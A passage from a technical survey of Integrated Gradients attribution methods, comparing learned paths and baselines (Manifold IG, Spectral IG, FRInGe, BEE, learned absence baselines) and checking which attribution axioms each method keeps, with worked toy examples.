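In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) look for the shortest path that stays among realistic images. They treat these images as a curved surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible images. A straight line between two photographs leaves this surface, and the classifier's gradients may be unreliable off the surface.

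Their method, Manifold IG, learns the surface with a variational autoencoder. It starts with a straight line between the latent codes of the baseline and the input, divided into steps. It then adjusts the codes in between to minimize

Σⱼ ‖g(zⱼ₊₁) − g(zⱼ)‖²

where g(zⱼ) is the image that the autoencoder produces from the j-th code. This makes the route between the two images short and its steps even. The method then integrates the classifier's gradient along these images.

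The path depends on the data but not on the classifier. Suppose all workers in the pay data lie on the curve x₂ = (x₁/2)², so the rate rises mainly at long hours. Following this curve from (0,0) to (2,1) attributes 0.67 to hours and 1.33 to the rate. If the workers lie on x₂ = √(x₁/2) instead, the rate rises mainly at short hours, and hours get 1.33 and the rate 0.67, even though the formula for pay and both endpoints are the same.

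On a dataset of pet photographs, small changes to the image altered Manifold IG's maps much less than IG's (0.17 against 0.87 on a measure of the largest change). Zaher and colleagues also tested attacks that leave the prediction unchanged but make IG's map resemble that of another image. With a VGG-16 network, the maps before and after the attack had a similarity of 0.87 for Manifold IG and 0.43 for IG, where 1 means identical. But these attacks targeted IG's straight path, and Zaher and colleagues note that new attacks could target Manifold IG.

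The autoencoder may also explain part of this stability, because it removes noise from the image before the classifier sees it. Zaher and colleagues retrained the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the maps explain a different classifier from the user's original. They also had to add all-black and all-white images to the autoencoder's training data to make the usual baselines part of the manifold. The path from a black image to a dog therefore partly reflects how the autoencoder learned to represent an image that doesn't belong among pet photographs.

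Spectral IG needs no second model. Kim and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split the difference between input and baseline, a grid of numbers, into layers. Each layer combines one pattern across the rows with one pattern down the columns. The method adds the layers from strongest to weakest, so large shapes tend to appear before fine texture. This order is optimal in that the first k layers approximate the full difference as closely as any k such layers can.

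Adding one complete layer after another would make the path jump, so the layers overlap. The overlap setting ω defaults to 0.4, and at ω = 1 the path becomes IG's straight line. On pet photographs with a ResNet18, increasing ω from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced insertion minus deletion from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below IG's 0.379.

Spectral IG's attributions also depend on how the features are arranged. If we write hours and rate next to each other in one row, their difference from the baseline has a single layer, so Spectral IG gives the same attributions as IG, (1,1). If we put them on the diagonal of a two-by-two grid with zeros elsewhere, each feature gets its own layer, and hours have the stronger one. With ω = 0.4, the attributions are about 0.06 for hours and 1.94 for the rate. This limits the method to data with a natural arrangement, such as the pixels of an image, and rules out data such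 as patient records, whose entries have no natural arrangement. In a small test on text, Spectral IG came close to IG's results only with a large overlap.

### A path through predictions

*FRInGe* defines its path by the model's predictions. The path starts at the class probabilities for the input and follows the Fisher–Rao geodesic to the point where all classes are equally likely. The square roots of the probabilities form a point on a sphere with radius 1, and the geodesic is the shortest arc between two such points. For two classes, the halfway point on the geodesic between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28), while a straight line would give (0.7, 0.3).

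This choice has a strong mathematical justification because, apart from an overall scale, Fisher–Rao distance is the only distance of its kind that stays the same when someone redescribes the data without losing relevant information. The arc is therefore not an adjustable setting.

The method places waypoints along the arc and repeatedly changes the image to move the model's prediction toward the next waypoint. The arc is unique, but many images give the same prediction at each waypoint, so the step-size limits and smoothness penalties mentioned earlier determine which images the path passes through.

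The smoothness penalties have a large effect. Without them, the attributions scored worse on all six networks tested. The results were also sensitive to the limit on pixel distance. The settings were chosen separately for each network, using an objective that included the insertion and deletion scores.

In this table, the first number is for ResNet-18 and the second is for Inception-v3. The magnitude score measures whether the sizes of the attributions, not just their order, match the rise in the model's confidence as pixels are added. Higher scores are better for every metric except deletion.

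| Method | Magnitude | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.443 / 0.673 | 0.415 / 0.647 | 0.178 / 0.271 |
| Blur IG | 0.577 / 0.735 | 0.563 / 0.758 | 0.096 / 0.174 |
| *FRInGe* | 0.597 / 0.761 | 0.492 / 0.709 | 0.130 / 0.240 |

*FRInGe* had a higher magnitude score than ten existing methods on five of the six networks, but Blur IG did better on insertion and deletion. Those tests replaced pixels with blurred ones, which may favor Blur IG. A simpler version of *FRInGe*, which merges all classes except the predicted one, improved insertion and deletion on five networks but usually lowered the magnitude score. Using a geodesic therefore still requires choosing how to group the classes.

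### Keeping the path and changing the weights

Entropy-Regularized IG suggests that a new path may not be necessary. Myana and colleagues keep the straight line from a black image but change how the features share the credit. At each step, the method divides the change in output using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i. These are the most even weights that still give a required amount of emphasis to features with large gradients. The temperature τ controls this emphasis. The weights always add up to 1, so completeness holds.

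In the pay example, the rate's derivative is twice that of the hours everywhere on the line. With a temperature of τ = 3, hours receive 0.76 and the rate receives 1.24. With τ = 0.3, hours receive 0.14 and the rate receives 1.86. With a very high τ, each receives 1. Changing the temperature can therefore alter the result about as much as changing the path.

The weights also give credit to features that don't affect the model's output. If we add a worker's shoe size to the data, its gradient is 0, but its weight is positive because exp(0) = 1. With τ = 3, shoe size receives 0.49 of the 2 units of pay, whereas any path integral would give it zero.

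Myana and colleagues prove that higher temperatures lower a bound on how much small changes to the input can shift the weights. The bound can't determine the best temperature, because an infinitely high one would produce perfectly stable weights that treat all features alike. They recommend τ = 3 based on experiments. They report that their attributions are 47 times as stable on average as those of the next-best method and locate objects about 24% better. On tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels, their average lead was 0.44%.

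### Do the criteria agree?

The pay example, with baseline (0,0) and input (2,1), shows how differently the criteria divide the same prediction:

| Criterion | Hours | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total absolute attribution | any share from 0 to 2 | the remainder |
| Shortest gradient length | any share from 0 to 2 | the remainder |
| Shortest gradient length, as approximated | 1 | 1 |
| Highest variance, one feature at a time | 2 or 0 | 0 or 2 |
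| Data manifold, rate rises at long hours | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Data manifold, rate rises at short hours | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Strongest layer first, features in a row | 1 | 1 |
| Strongest layer first, features on a diagonal | 0.06 | 1.94 |

SAMP can't break its tie either. The gradient at (0,0) is zero for both features, so the result depends on which feature the software lists first. *FRInGe* doesn't apply because pay has no class probabilities.

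Experiments could still favor one criterion if its paths did better with every baseline. Kim and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet by insertion minus deletion:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
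| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG scores best on all three networks, and also did so in four of six comparisons on pets and flowers. The top two methods in the table are the two that show coarse structure first. The result for Manifold IG is less conclusive, because Kim and colleagues adjusted its path only twice per image, while its inventors allowed up to 300 rounds.

But the methods in this table don't all start from the same baseline. In the first section's baseline test, Kim and colleagues gave three methods the same baselines on ResNet18. Spectral IG led IG by 0.189 with a black image but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, so changing the baseline removed most of the best path's advantage over the straight line. With a mean-color image, Guided IG scored slightly higher than Spectral IG (0.332 against 0.325).

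The criteria favor different kinds of explanations. High variance favors a few important features, while the entropy weights spread credit evenly unless the gradients differ. The no-cancellation axiom treats opposing attributions as errors. Salek and Enguehard point out that a path restricted to realistic data may hide a classifier's biases, while a path based on the classifier's gradients can make them more visible. A doctor might reasonably prefer the realistic path, and someone auditing the classifier might prefer the gradient-based one.

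Mathematical optimality doesn't resolve these differences. Kim and colleagues state that the optimality of their layers justifies how they construct the path, not the faithfulness of the resulting attributions. The same applies to the other criteria. A real order of events, which the pixels of a photograph lack, would be a stronger reason to prefer one path. If a contract fixes the worker's rate before any work begins, the path that raises the rate first matches what happened, and it attributes all the pay to the hours.

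## What does a baseline learn when it is trained on a score?

Researchers disagree about which baseline is best and about how best to test an explanation. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) addresses both disagreements by letting the user pick an evaluation score and then training the choice of baseline to do well on it.

### How BEE chooses a baseline

BEE stands for Baseline Exploration-Exploitation. In the main experiments, it integrates over the activations in the network's last convolutional or attention layer instead of over pixels, so its baselines are sets of activations. They come from five families, which adapt the alternatives from the first section to activations: constant values, blurred copies of the input, uniform noise, Gaussian noise centered on the input, and training data. BEE draws the constant values, the noise and the blur width at random each time. For the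 training-data family, it averages the activations from 100 other images.

BEE learns which family suits which image by trial and error. For each training image, it does the following:

1. A second network, which starts as a copy of the classifier's backbone, turns the image into a list of numbers c.
2. Each family has its own list of weights w. BEE keeps an estimate of these weights and of their uncertainty, draws random weights accordingly, and picks the family with the highest c · w.
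3. It draws a baseline from that family and computes an attribution map.
4. It computes the chosen score for the map and ranks it against earlier scores. A map that beats 80% of earlier ones earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and −1 otherwise.
5. It adjusts the second network and the family's weights to predict the reward better, and lowers its uncertainty about those weights.

The random draw in step 2 provides the exploration. A family that BEE has rarely tried has uncertain weights, so it occasionally gets a high value and BEE tries it again.

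Training uses 5,000 ImageNet images and is repeated for each score. To explain a new image, BEE draws eight baselines, computes a map from each and selects the map with the best score. An optional finetuned version continues training during these eight draws.

Barkan and colleagues tested BEE on ImageNet's validation images with five networks and eight scores, and it beat every rival on every score. On ResNet101, the finetuned version scored 51.73 on insertion, while the best rival, Grad-CAM, scored 48.14. Much of the gain over plain IG came from moving IG from pixels to the last layer, which raised its insertion score from 39.87 to 47.53. The rest of BEE added 4.2 points. On deletion, the change of layer didn't help, but the rest of BEE improved the score from 13.72 to 10.42.

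Tailoring the family to the image added little. The version that trains in advance but doesn't finetune scored 51.15 on insertion. A version that omitted the second network and learned only how often each family succeeded overall scored 50.19.

### Different scores favor different baselines

Barkan and colleagues counted how often each family produced the best map for an image. The table shows the shares for five of the eight scores on ResNet101. The recovery test starts from a blurred image and sharpens the highest-ranked parts first.

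| Family | Insertion | Removing lowest-ranked pixels first | Deletion | Removing highest-ranked pixels first | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Uniform noise | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Blur | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Constant | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Training data | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

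The network is the same in every column, but Gaussian noise wins most often on insertion and uniform noise on deletion. So what BEE learns depends on the score as well as the model. Even the most frequent winners lose on about half of the images or more.

The eight scores are also less independent than they look. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels from a photograph produces much the same images as adding the highest-ranked ones to a black picture, so the first two columns measure nearly the same thing. The next two columns are also nearly equivalent to each other. Yet training data scored best on 13% of images in one column of this second pair and 2% in the other, so small details of a test can change the ranking of the less successful families.

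A family can have a high win rate even if its typical map isn't good, because maps that vary a lot from draw to draw have a better chance of producing an unusually high score. The training-data family averages 100 maps, which gives nearly the same result each time. This may be part of the reason it seldom wins.

### The score that selects the map also grades it

BEE's final step chooses the best of eight maps by the same score that the results table reports. This alone would improve the results. If the scores of an image's maps were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the best of eight would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Without finetuning, increasing the number of draws from 4 to 64 improved deletion from 12.12 to 8.47 and insertion from 50.66 to 53.12, with the network and the learned mixture of baselines unchanged.

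The rival methods got only one attempt per image. BEE also trains and selects separately for each score, so the eight results in its row of the table can come from eight different maps of the same photograph, and no single map has been shown to achieve all of them.

The selection uses no hidden information. The score needs only the image, the network and the class to explain, so a user can compute it for a new photograph too. The results show that BEE finds maps with better scores, but not that these maps describe the network better in any way the score doesn't measure. Selecting the map by one score and grading it by another would be more convincing, but none of the paper's tables does this.

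The pay example shows how arbitrary choices in a score can determine which baseline is selected. For two hours at a rate of 1, the baseline (0,1) gave all the credit to hours, and (2,0) gave it all to the rate. Suppose we choose between them with a deletion test that replaces deleted values with those of a typical worker. If that worker does one hour at a rate of 1, deleting the hours lowers pay from 2 to 1, while deleting the rate changes nothing, so the test selects the baseline that credits hours. If the typical worker does two hours at a rate of 0.5, the test selects the baseline that credits the rate. If deleted values are replaced with zeros, deleting either one lowers pay to zero, so the two baselines tie.

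BEE's deletion test replaces pixels with black. Barkan and colleagues report that the trends stayed the same with other replacements, which makes it less likely that BEE's lead depends on that color. They also argue, reasonably, that each score captures a different aspect of an explanation, so until researchers agree on one score, users should be able to optimize for the aspect that matters to them. They acknowledge that users often want one explanation that does well on several scores, and suggest a combined reward as future work.

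Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, make a stronger case for this approach. They argue that if a score defines a good explanation, it makes sense to search for the explanation with the best score. Their search ranks the words of a sentence one at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On movie reviews, it achieved 0.720 on a combined deletion and insertion score, compared with 0.649 for the next-best method and 0.481 for IG. They also ran the kind of test that BEE lacks. The search did well on average on scores it hadn't optimized, and it was competitive on tasks with known answers.

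Optimizing a score therefore doesn't have to ruin an explanation, but this approach makes the baseline unnecessary. *Learn to Rank* (2026) similarly trains a network to directly produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. If the score is the goal, a baseline only limits which maps the method can return. Zhou and Shah also point out that for any explanation method, someone can define a score on which it comes first, such as closeness to that method's own output. Ranking first on a score therefore means little without a separate reason to trust that score.

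Two papers give reasons to doubt these scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized the insertion score for images and found that it can stay high even when the internal features that supported the prediction have changed. The selected pixels may then produce the right output through different features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) manipulated the scores without improving the explanations. It made a language model behave differently on masked inputs, which is possible because masked text looks different from ordinary text.

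### Learning what "absent" means

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, also learn baseline values, but their target comes from a theory of what it means for a feature to be absent. They break the model's output down into patterns, each of which is active only when all of its features are present. The effect of the pattern formed by a set of features S is

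U_S = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} · v(T)

where v(T) is the output when the features in T keep their values and all others take their baseline values. The alternating signs remove the effects of smaller patterns, which leaves only what the features in S contribute jointly. A Shapley value gives each feature an equal share of every pattern it belongs to.

Absent features should switch off the patterns they belong to without creating new ones. Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one that explains the model with the fewest patterns. In the pay example, the baseline (0,0) gives one pattern, hours and rate together, with an effect of 2. The baseline (1, 0.5) gives four patterns with an effect of 0.5 each: hours, rate, both together, and the pay that remains when both are "absent". Ren and colleagues prove that, for a product like this one, m wrong baseline values can turn one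 pattern into as many as 2^m.

Counting patterns directly takes too long, because n features can form 2^n of them. Wrong baseline values tend to create patterns with few features, so the loss used in practice penalizes those patterns. It measures how much the output changes on average when a feature is added to a small set of others, and adds up the sizes of these changes over many inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the baseline to reduce the total.

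A worker has hours x₁ and rate x₂, and the baseline is (b₁, b₂). Adding the hours while the rate is absent, meaning held at b₂, changes pay by (x₁ − b₁) · b₂. If hours vary across workers, this change is zero for all of them only when b₂ = 0. The same argument for the rate gives b₁ = 0. The loss therefore selects (0,0), while the requirement of zero output allowed any baseline of the form (a,0).

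Ren and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic functions whose correct baseline values, all 0 or 1, they could work out. The method got at least 98% of these values right, whether the search started at 0, 0.5 or 1. On a set of functions from earlier work, it got between 87% and 92% right. These figures are generous because any value within 0.5 of the correct one counted as right, but it is encouraging that the starting point had little effect. On real data, searches that started at zero and at the feature averages also reached similar values, except for a few features.

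A stricter test compared Shapley values with known answers and allowed an error of 0.01. The learned baseline got all of them right, compared with 83% for a baseline of zeros and 73% for a baseline of averages. However, the known answers depend on the same preference for few patterns. One function contained the term −1.98 · x₆ · (x₄ − 0.94), with both features equal to 1. The learned baseline gave x₆ an attribution of −0.06, and the zero baseline gave it 0.87. Ren and colleagues consider the positive value wrong because the coefficient is negative. But when x₄ is 0, changing x₆ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.86, so the positive value is correct for a comparison with zero.

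The simplest baseline can also be the wrong one for the user's question. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two detectors reports smoke, so f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), where 1 means smoke. If all four combinations of readings are equally common, the loss is lowest at the baseline (1,1), because changing one detector's reading doesn't affect the alarm while the other reports smoke. When both detectors report smoke, the input equals this baseline, so both get zero credit even though the alarm is sounding. Someone who wants to know why it went off would compare the input with a house without smoke, (0,0), and each detector would get half the credit.

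A theoretical target still has an advantage over a benchmark. The learned baseline doesn't change when someone prefers a different score, and people can examine the reasoning behind it, as the alarm example does. With BEE, a user who objects to the baseline can only choose another score. But Ren and colleagues also have to assume that the right description of a model is the simplest one in terms of patterns that require all their features.

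### Weighting and sampling several baselines

Other methods keep a set of candidate baselines and weight each one. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, propose a method that an earlier version of the paper called Weighted Average Gradients. The method computes an IG map from each baseline and counts how many of the map's highest-ranked pixels must be masked to halve the network's output. A baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count. If the map from one of two baselines needs 100 pixels masked and the other needs 400, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

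The default set contains six baselines: black, white, the image's median color, the average color of its corners and two images of random noise. Compared with an equally weighted average, the weighted average improved deletion scores by 27% and overlap with the outline of the object by 12% across seven networks, but took 5.7 times as long.

The gain in deletion is partly built in, because the training criterion, the number of pixels needed to halve the output, is one point on the deletion curve. The gain in overlap is better evidence because the weights don't use the outlines, though it has the usual limits of tests based on human annotations. Tran and colleagues call their criterion a proxy. They took the threshold of one half from toxicology, where researchers report the dose that kills half of the test animals, and they got similar results with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. The choice of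 candidates is harder to defend, because the weights can only favor the best of the six candidates.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) weights replacement words by how uncertain they leave the model. This improved deletion and insertion scores on several text tasks. But the method multiplies the prediction without the original word by a weight between 0 and 1, and doesn't rescale the weights to average 1. If a word has no effect on a prediction of 0.9 and its replacement has a weight of 0.5, the word gets an attribution of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 instead of zero.

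Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, draw baselines from the straight line between an initial baseline and the input, and average the IG results. They prove that this is the same as running IG once and multiplying the gradient at each point α by the probability that the sampled baseline lies before that point. With uniform sampling, this weight is α. The method therefore needs no more computation than IG. It doesn't use the model to choose the baselines, so the user still has to supply the initial baseline and a sampling distribution.

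Kamalov and colleagues justify the method by saying it resists noise. If the gradient contains independent random noise at each point, uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third, and tests on three small functions with added noise confirmed this reduction. But the method also shrinks the attributions. For a linear function it halves them, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attributions. Halving IG's attributions would cut the variance to a quarter and leave the attribution map looking the same.

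The weights also emphasize the part of the path near the input, where image classifiers are often saturated. If the initial baseline is black, a black pixel in the input still gets zero attribution, because that pixel is also black in every sampled baseline.

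## Which guarantees survive when the model picks its own baseline or path?

Sundararajan and colleagues originally justified IG with axioms, which are properties that every attribution method should have, and argued that these lead to IG. They relied on axioms rather than benchmark scores because no test they could think of separated a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the data. The papers on Guided IG and Boundary IG claim many of the same axioms, but the theorems that connect the axioms to IG assume that the baseline and the path don't depend on the model.

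### The axioms

The argument for IG uses five axioms besides completeness. A(f) is the list of attributions for a model f, and Aᵢ(f) is the attribution of feature i. The input x and the baseline x′ stay fixed.

- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ(f) ≠ 0.
- Dummy: if changing feature i never changes f, then Aᵢ(f) = 0.
- Linearity: A(a·f + b·g) = a·A(f) + b·A(g) for any models f and g and any numbers a and b.
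- Symmetry: if swapping the values of features i and j never changes f, and if xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(f) = Aⱼ(f).
- Implementation invariance: if f and g return the same output for every input, then A(f) = A(g), even if f and g are networks with different weights.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity where the output has saturated. Linearity matters when averaging the outputs of several networks, because the attributions for the averaged output are then the average of the networks' attributions. Implementation invariance means that networks computing the same function get the same attributions, even if training gave them different weights.

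### Do the axioms leave only path methods?

Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They took this from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing, the problem of dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over from cost sharing to neural networks. In cost sharing, a participant who demands more never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this admits methods that the theorem excluded.

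Their counterexample works with our pay model, f = x₁ · x₂. The baseline is (0,0) and the input is one unpaid hour, (1,0). Suppose the path raises the rate to 1, then adds the hour, then cuts the rate back to 0. Hours receive an attribution of 1 and the rate receives −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but the theorem concerns monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Pay never falls when hours or the rate rise, so a monotone path between these two points can't produce a negative attribution, and neither can an average of such paths.

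Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value toward its input value never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths. A similar result holds for ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along the kinks where the gradient is undefined. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

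In the repaired theorem, the weights of the average can depend on x and x′ but not on f. A method that uses the model to choose its path therefore violates at least one of the axioms, unless its results match such an average for every model.

### Does symmetry pick out the straight line?

The 2017 paper also claimed that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) disproved this too. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline, so a method can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and any other path elsewhere. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless another path is justified.

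The gap matters even for the pay model, where hours and rate are interchangeable in the formula. If a worker does two hours at a rate of 1, the two inputs have different values, so symmetry doesn't constrain their attributions. From the baseline (0,0), the attributions (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) all satisfy it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a feature is converted to other units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. The path for any input and baseline must then be a stretched copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. All features have equal values at both ends of the zeros-to-ones path, so symmetry applies to every pair of them and leaves the straight line as the only possible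 monotone path.

This result covers methods that use a single path. Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy the same axioms. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

The proportionality axiom does rule out Shapley values. It requires attributions from a zero baseline to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum. This requirement is natural for investors who put money into a common fund, but less so for pixels. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and treat the extra axioms as a guide to where IG is suitable.

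### How linearity fails

Guided IG moves the features with the smallest partial derivatives first, and this order changes when we add two models. The earlier pay example for Guided IG has baseline (1,0) and input (2,1). F = x₁ · x₂ is ordinary pay, and G = 5x₁ is a bonus of 5 per hour, whatever the rate.

| Model | Feature that moves first | Hours | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | hours | 0 | 2 |
| G | rate | 5 | 0 |
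| Sum of the two rows above | | 5 | 2 |
| F + G | rate | 6 | 1 |

For F + G, the partial derivatives at the baseline are 5 for hours and 1 for the rate, so the rate rises first. The worker has only one hour at that point, so the rate receives an attribution of 1. The second hour then adds 1 in ordinary pay and 5 in bonus. All three runs satisfy completeness, but the last two rows of the table differ.

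The bonus doesn't depend on the rate, but adding it halves the rate's attribution. A lemma by Lundstrom and colleagues rules this out for any method that satisfies linearity and dummy. If two models have the same partial derivative with respect to a feature, their difference doesn't depend on that feature. The feature's attribution for the difference is then zero by dummy, so its attribution is the same in both models by linearity. F and F + G have the same partial derivative with respect to the rate, and IG gives the rate 1.5 in both.

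Kapishnikov and colleagues listed additivity among the properties that deserved further study, and this example shows that Guided IG lacks it. A hospital that averages two networks' predictions therefore can't explain the result by averaging their Guided IG maps. Guided IG still respects scaling, the other part of linearity. Doubling a model's output doubles every derivative and leaves their order unchanged, so the path stays the same and the attributions double.

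A change of units can have the same effect as adding a model. If we record working time in minutes, the partial derivative of F + G with respect to it drops from 5 to 0.083, so working time changes first along the path. The attributions change from (6,1) to (5,2), which violates affine scale invariance.

Letting the model choose the baseline also breaks linearity, even when the path is a straight line. For the input (1,1), Boundary IG gives (1,0) for the margin x₁ and (1,1) for the margin x₁ + x₂. For their sum, 2x₁ + x₂, it gives (2.4, 0.6) instead of the (2,1) that linearity requires, because the nearest boundary point has moved. Adding a constant to the margin also moves the boundary and can change the attributions, even though a constant depends on no feature. That is reasonable if we want to explain a decision, since a lender that raises its cutoff makes different decisions from the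 same scores. But because linearity fails, Wang and colleagues are wrong to say that Boundary IG satisfies every axiom that IG does.

The same reasoning applies to maximum-entropy baselines and to reference sets chosen by the model's predictions. Lundstrom and colleagues show that IG averaged over a fixed distribution of baselines keeps linearity and dummy, along with suitable versions of completeness, sensitivity and symmetry, so averaging alone doesn't cause the problem.

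### When completeness implies sensitivity

Sundararajan and colleagues derived sensitivity from completeness, reasoning that if only one feature differs between baseline and input, that feature must receive the whole change in output. This assumes the other features receive nothing, which is true on a monotone path because their values stay constant.

A path that reverses direction can break the rule. Suppose the baseline is one hour at a rate of 1 and the input is two hours at the same rate, so pay rises from 1 to 2. The path first cuts the rate to 0, then adds the second hour, then restores the rate. The rate receives −1 when it is cut and 2 when it is restored. Hours receive 0 because they change while the rate is 0, even though they are the only feature that differs between the baseline and the input. The attributions still add up to 1, as completeness requires.

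This example contradicts Kapishnikov and colleagues' claim that every adaptive path method satisfies sensitivity. Guided IG does satisfy sensitivity, because it moves each pixel only toward its final value.

Blur IG has no such protection. For example, if a white pixel p and its black neighbor q are surrounded by black, heavy blurring turns both black. As the blur is removed, p rises from 0 to 1, while q brightens and then darkens again. A simplified version of this path runs in straight lines from (p, q) = (0, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). The model f = p − 4pq outputs 0 at the start and 1 at the end, but p receives an attribution of 0 and q receives 1, even though q has the same value at both ends.

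### The dispute over symmetry

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG satisfies symmetry, which seems to conflict with the claim that only IG does. They reply that IG's path works for every function, whereas Guided IG finds a path suited to the given function. In the proof, if two features are interchangeable and currently have equal values, their partial derivatives are equal. Guided IG then moves both or neither, so their values stay equal along the whole path and they receive equal attributions. The published pseudocode keeps tied pixels together because it selects every pixel at or below a threshold.

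The guarantee holds, but a small change in the baseline can shift all the credit to one feature. For f = x₁ · x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), Guided IG gives each feature ½. If we move the baseline to (0.01, 0), the derivative is 0 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂, so x₁, which has the smaller derivative, moves first and the attribution becomes (0,1). With the baseline (0, 0.01), it becomes (1,0).

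The proof that Guided IG preserves symmetry also works for AGI in many cases, so Wang and colleagues' objection that AGI's curved path violates symmetry doesn't hold in general. Two features with equal values take equal steps if they are interchangeable in both the predicted class's score and the score of the rival class that guides the path. With only two classes, features that are interchangeable in one score are also interchangeable in the other, because each probability is 1 minus the other. With more classes, a rival's score may treat the features differently even though the predicted class's score doesn't. Their values can then differ along the path and become equal again at the end, in which case AGI can violate symmetry as Wang and colleagues claim.

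Boundary IG satisfies the symmetry axiom partly because the axiom often doesn't apply. Suppose a classifier predicts "paid" wherever hours (x₁) times rate (x₂) is positive. For the input (1,1), the boundary points (0,1) and (1,0) are equally close. Using (0,1) as the baseline gives all the credit to hours, while using (1,0) gives it all to the rate. Either way, two interchangeable features with equal input values receive attributions of 1 and 0. This doesn't violate symmetry, because their values differ in the chosen baseline.

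The example also shows that a small change to the input can move all of the attribution from one feature to the other. At (1, 1.01), the nearest boundary point is (0, 1.01), so hours receive all the attribution. At (1.01, 1), all of it goes to the rate instead. IG with a fixed baseline of (0,0) gives 0.505 to each feature in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG attributions with a fixed baseline can't jump like this if the model's gradient changes smoothly, and they give an upper limit on how fast the attributions can change.

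Blur IG violates symmetry because a pixel's path depends on its neighbors. Suppose two pixels both go from 1 when fully blurred to 2 in the sharp image. The first has bright surroundings and reaches 3 at an intermediate blur, while the second is still at 1. If the model multiplies the two pixels and the path is straight between these stages, the first pixel receives an attribution of 0.5 and the second receives 2.5.

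### The axioms compared

The table treats each method's final baseline as x′. For AGI, it covers a single route toward one rival class.

| Axiom | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG | AGI | Boundary IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | yes | yes | no | not guaranteed | yes |
| Dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | no | if the rival's score is symmetric too | yes, but it often doesn't apply |
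| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | only with an exact search |
| Non-decreasing positivity | yes | yes | no | not guaranteed | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | no | no | no | no |

Every method satisfies the dummy axiom, because each multiplies a feature's change along the path by the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature, which is always zero if the model ignores the feature. Blur IG preserves linearity because its path depends on the image but not on the model. It loses affine scale invariance because blurring mixes neighboring pixels, so rescaling one pixel also changes the path of the others.

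Boundary IG's search has a time budget, so if two networks compute the same function but one runs more slowly, the attacks may find a different baseline for it. IG², which isn't in the table, has a more basic problem with implementation invariance, because its search depends on distances inside the network. If we multiply one unit's output in the penultimate layer by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but both the distances and the route change.

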